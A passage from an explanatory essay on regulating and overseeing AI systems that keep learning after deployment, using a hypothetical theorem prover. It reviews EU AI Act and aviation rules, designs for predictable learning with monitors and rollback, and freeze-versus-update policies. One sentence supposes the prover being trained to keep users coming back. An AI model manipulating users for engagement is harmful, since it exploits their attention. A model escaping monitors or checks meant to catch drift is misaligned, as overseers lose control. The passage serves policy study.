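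A substantial modification triggers a new assessment. According to Recital 128 in the Act's preamble, a change should count as substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose or might affect whether the system complies with the law. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43.4 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment. Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires providers of these systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

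The law is less precise than the American guidance about what a provider has to plan. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not specify how detailed the description of future changes must be. Almost any learning would be exempt if "improves with use" were enough, but most would not be if the provider had to describe every new behaviour.

Manufacturers often choose a static model to avoid the paperwork and cost of another assessment, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The reform would add change control plans to EU medical device law. But manufacturers could plan only for changes they can foresee, and developers of the most innovative systems often can't foresee how their systems will change. The same limitation would affect an open-ended prover, whose users want it to find techniques that nobody expected.

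The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In general, high-risk systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, which gives providers another reason not to change them.

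Aviation authorities are stricter about learning during use. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers only systems that finish learning before approval. In both places, a retrained model counts as a change to an approved design, so the authority or an organisation it has authorised must approve it before it enters service. The EU's 2026 law also amended its aviation rules, and according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, these amendments determine how the EU regulates AI inside an aircraft.

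A prover sold only as a mathematical tool would probably fall outside all these rules. They would matter if a manufacturer built it into a medical device or an aircraft. Even then, a regulator would start from a stated purpose, such as detecting a particular disease. "Proving theorems" is a much broader purpose that would also cover the shipping firm's requests.

### Learning that people can still assess

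Regulators mostly allow changes described in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that developers instead build systems whose learning is easier to forecast, which might avoid the extreme sensitivity and hidden end states that can make a forecast fail. They offer four designs as promising but untested directions.

In the simplest to analyse, the update rule is contractive, which means that it brings different versions of the system closer together. If two copies in states z and z′ receive the same experience e, the rule U satisfies

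distance(U(z, e), U(z′, e)) ≤ q × distance(z, z′), with q below 1

If q is 0.9, at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the original difference is left after 50 updates. A tester who didn't know the prover's exact starting state could still forecast its state after a given series of problems. The drawback is that old lessons fade in the same way, so a technique the prover learned 50 updates ago would have almost no effect unless later problems kept reinforcing it.

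A predictable learner can still leave its domain. Suppose a number s between 0 and 1 measures how far the prover has specialised in business problems, and each update moves it a tenth of the way towards the share b of business problems in the latest batch:

s′ = 0.9s + 0.1b

This rule is contractive. If the prover starts at 0 and then receives only business problems, s reaches 0.90 after 22 updates. The testers could calculate this before release, but the builders would still have to decide that 0.90 was too high and act on it.

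Developers can also choose what a system seeks when it directs its own learning. Curiosity leads a system to states it would not otherwise reach, which shows testers more of what it could become but also makes small differences between copies matter more. A system that tries to minimise surprise is steadier, though it may settle into a habit that is hard to break. A curious theorem prover might look for strange new structures. One that avoided surprise might keep proving variations on theorems it already knew, which would make it easier to assess but much less useful for research.

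Gated adaptation limits a system's experience to the amount it can accumulate before forecasts become unreliable. If forecasts are useful only while a difference stays below about one part in a thousand, and a difference of one part in a million doubles with every session, the limit is about ten sessions, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. The system could then stop learning or return to an earlier state. If the builders instead tested its new state and allowed ten more sessions, they would in effect be updating it in checked steps.

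The last design pauses or reverses learning when a monitor detects that the system is becoming unpredictable or heading for a state that nobody has studied. Reversal is easier if the new learning is stored separately. Transformer describes a common method, low-rank adaptation, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. Developers can remove the added weights to restore the original model. Systems with several parts that all learn are harder to repair because, as Liu pointed out, it may be unclear which part caused a mistake.

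Rolling the prover back would not recall proofs it had already released, and the same users could push it in the same direction again. Rollback also depends on the monitor detecting the problem in time. Pacchiardi and colleagues would add other protections, including memories that people can read and channels for reporting problems, like those for the side effects of medicines. They acknowledge that all of this would be voluntary, and that market pressure would lead only some developers to adopt it.

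### Three policies for the prover

If the builders freeze the prover and give it no memory, the results of their pre-release tests still hold for the inputs they tested. The shipping firm can still send all six of its requests, and the prover may still plan voyages and fit formulas to sales. But it won't get better at this work from one request to the next, and its work for the firm won't affect its work for a graph theorist.

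The frozen prover will become outdated, though. New releases of Lean will break some of its proofs, and users will have to supply new definitions every time. An attacker who finds a weakness can keep exploiting it until the builders replace the prover.

With checked updates, the builders could write a plan like the change control plan for a medical device. It might allow the prover to learn new Lean commands and train on proofs from an agreed list of mathematical subjects, but not to get better at predicting customers. Each version would have to pass tests of its mathematics and tests for abilities it is not supposed to gain. The builders would compare it with both the previous version and the release version, and they could try to keep the shipping firm's problems out of the training data.

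People can check each update more carefully when updates are less frequent. Suppose the builders have 2,000 hours a year for reviews. If they update the prover every five hours, as Cursor can with Composer, they have a little over an hour for each of about 1,750 versions. If they update it monthly, they have about 167 hours for each. A monthly version will have changed more, so there is more to check, but reviewers have time to run tests that can't be automated and to investigate strange results before anyone uses the new version.

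Even a long review can find only what the builders thought to test for, and they would have trouble deciding which of the firm's problems to remove before training.

A prover left to learn freely would be the most useful to someone developing a new theory. It could pick up the mathematician's notation and methods within days and build on them for years. But its habits could also spread, its tests could go out of date, and an attacker could work on it continuously. Lambert saw a further danger in fast, personal feedback between users and a system that a company owns. A company that earned money from time spent with the prover might train it to keep people coming back, and the kernel would still accept its proofs.

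The builders could limit the damage by giving each user a separate copy. The shipping firm's copy would then become a business planner without changing anyone else's. But the builders would have to test a separate copy for every user, and the firm's copy would still be outside the domain.

For most purposes, checked updates look like the best of the three options for the prover. They let it keep up with mathematics, and waiting a month for an improvement is a fairly minor inconvenience for a mathematician. Freezing makes more sense where a mistake could be very harmful and the work changes slowly. Letting a system learn freely is easiest to justify where its builders can throw the result away.

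AlphaProof's specialist copies each learn from a single hard problem. The prover's builders could similarly make a copy for a new theory, let it learn for several days and delete it once the kernel accepts the proof. The main prover would be unchanged unless its builders later trained it on that proof.
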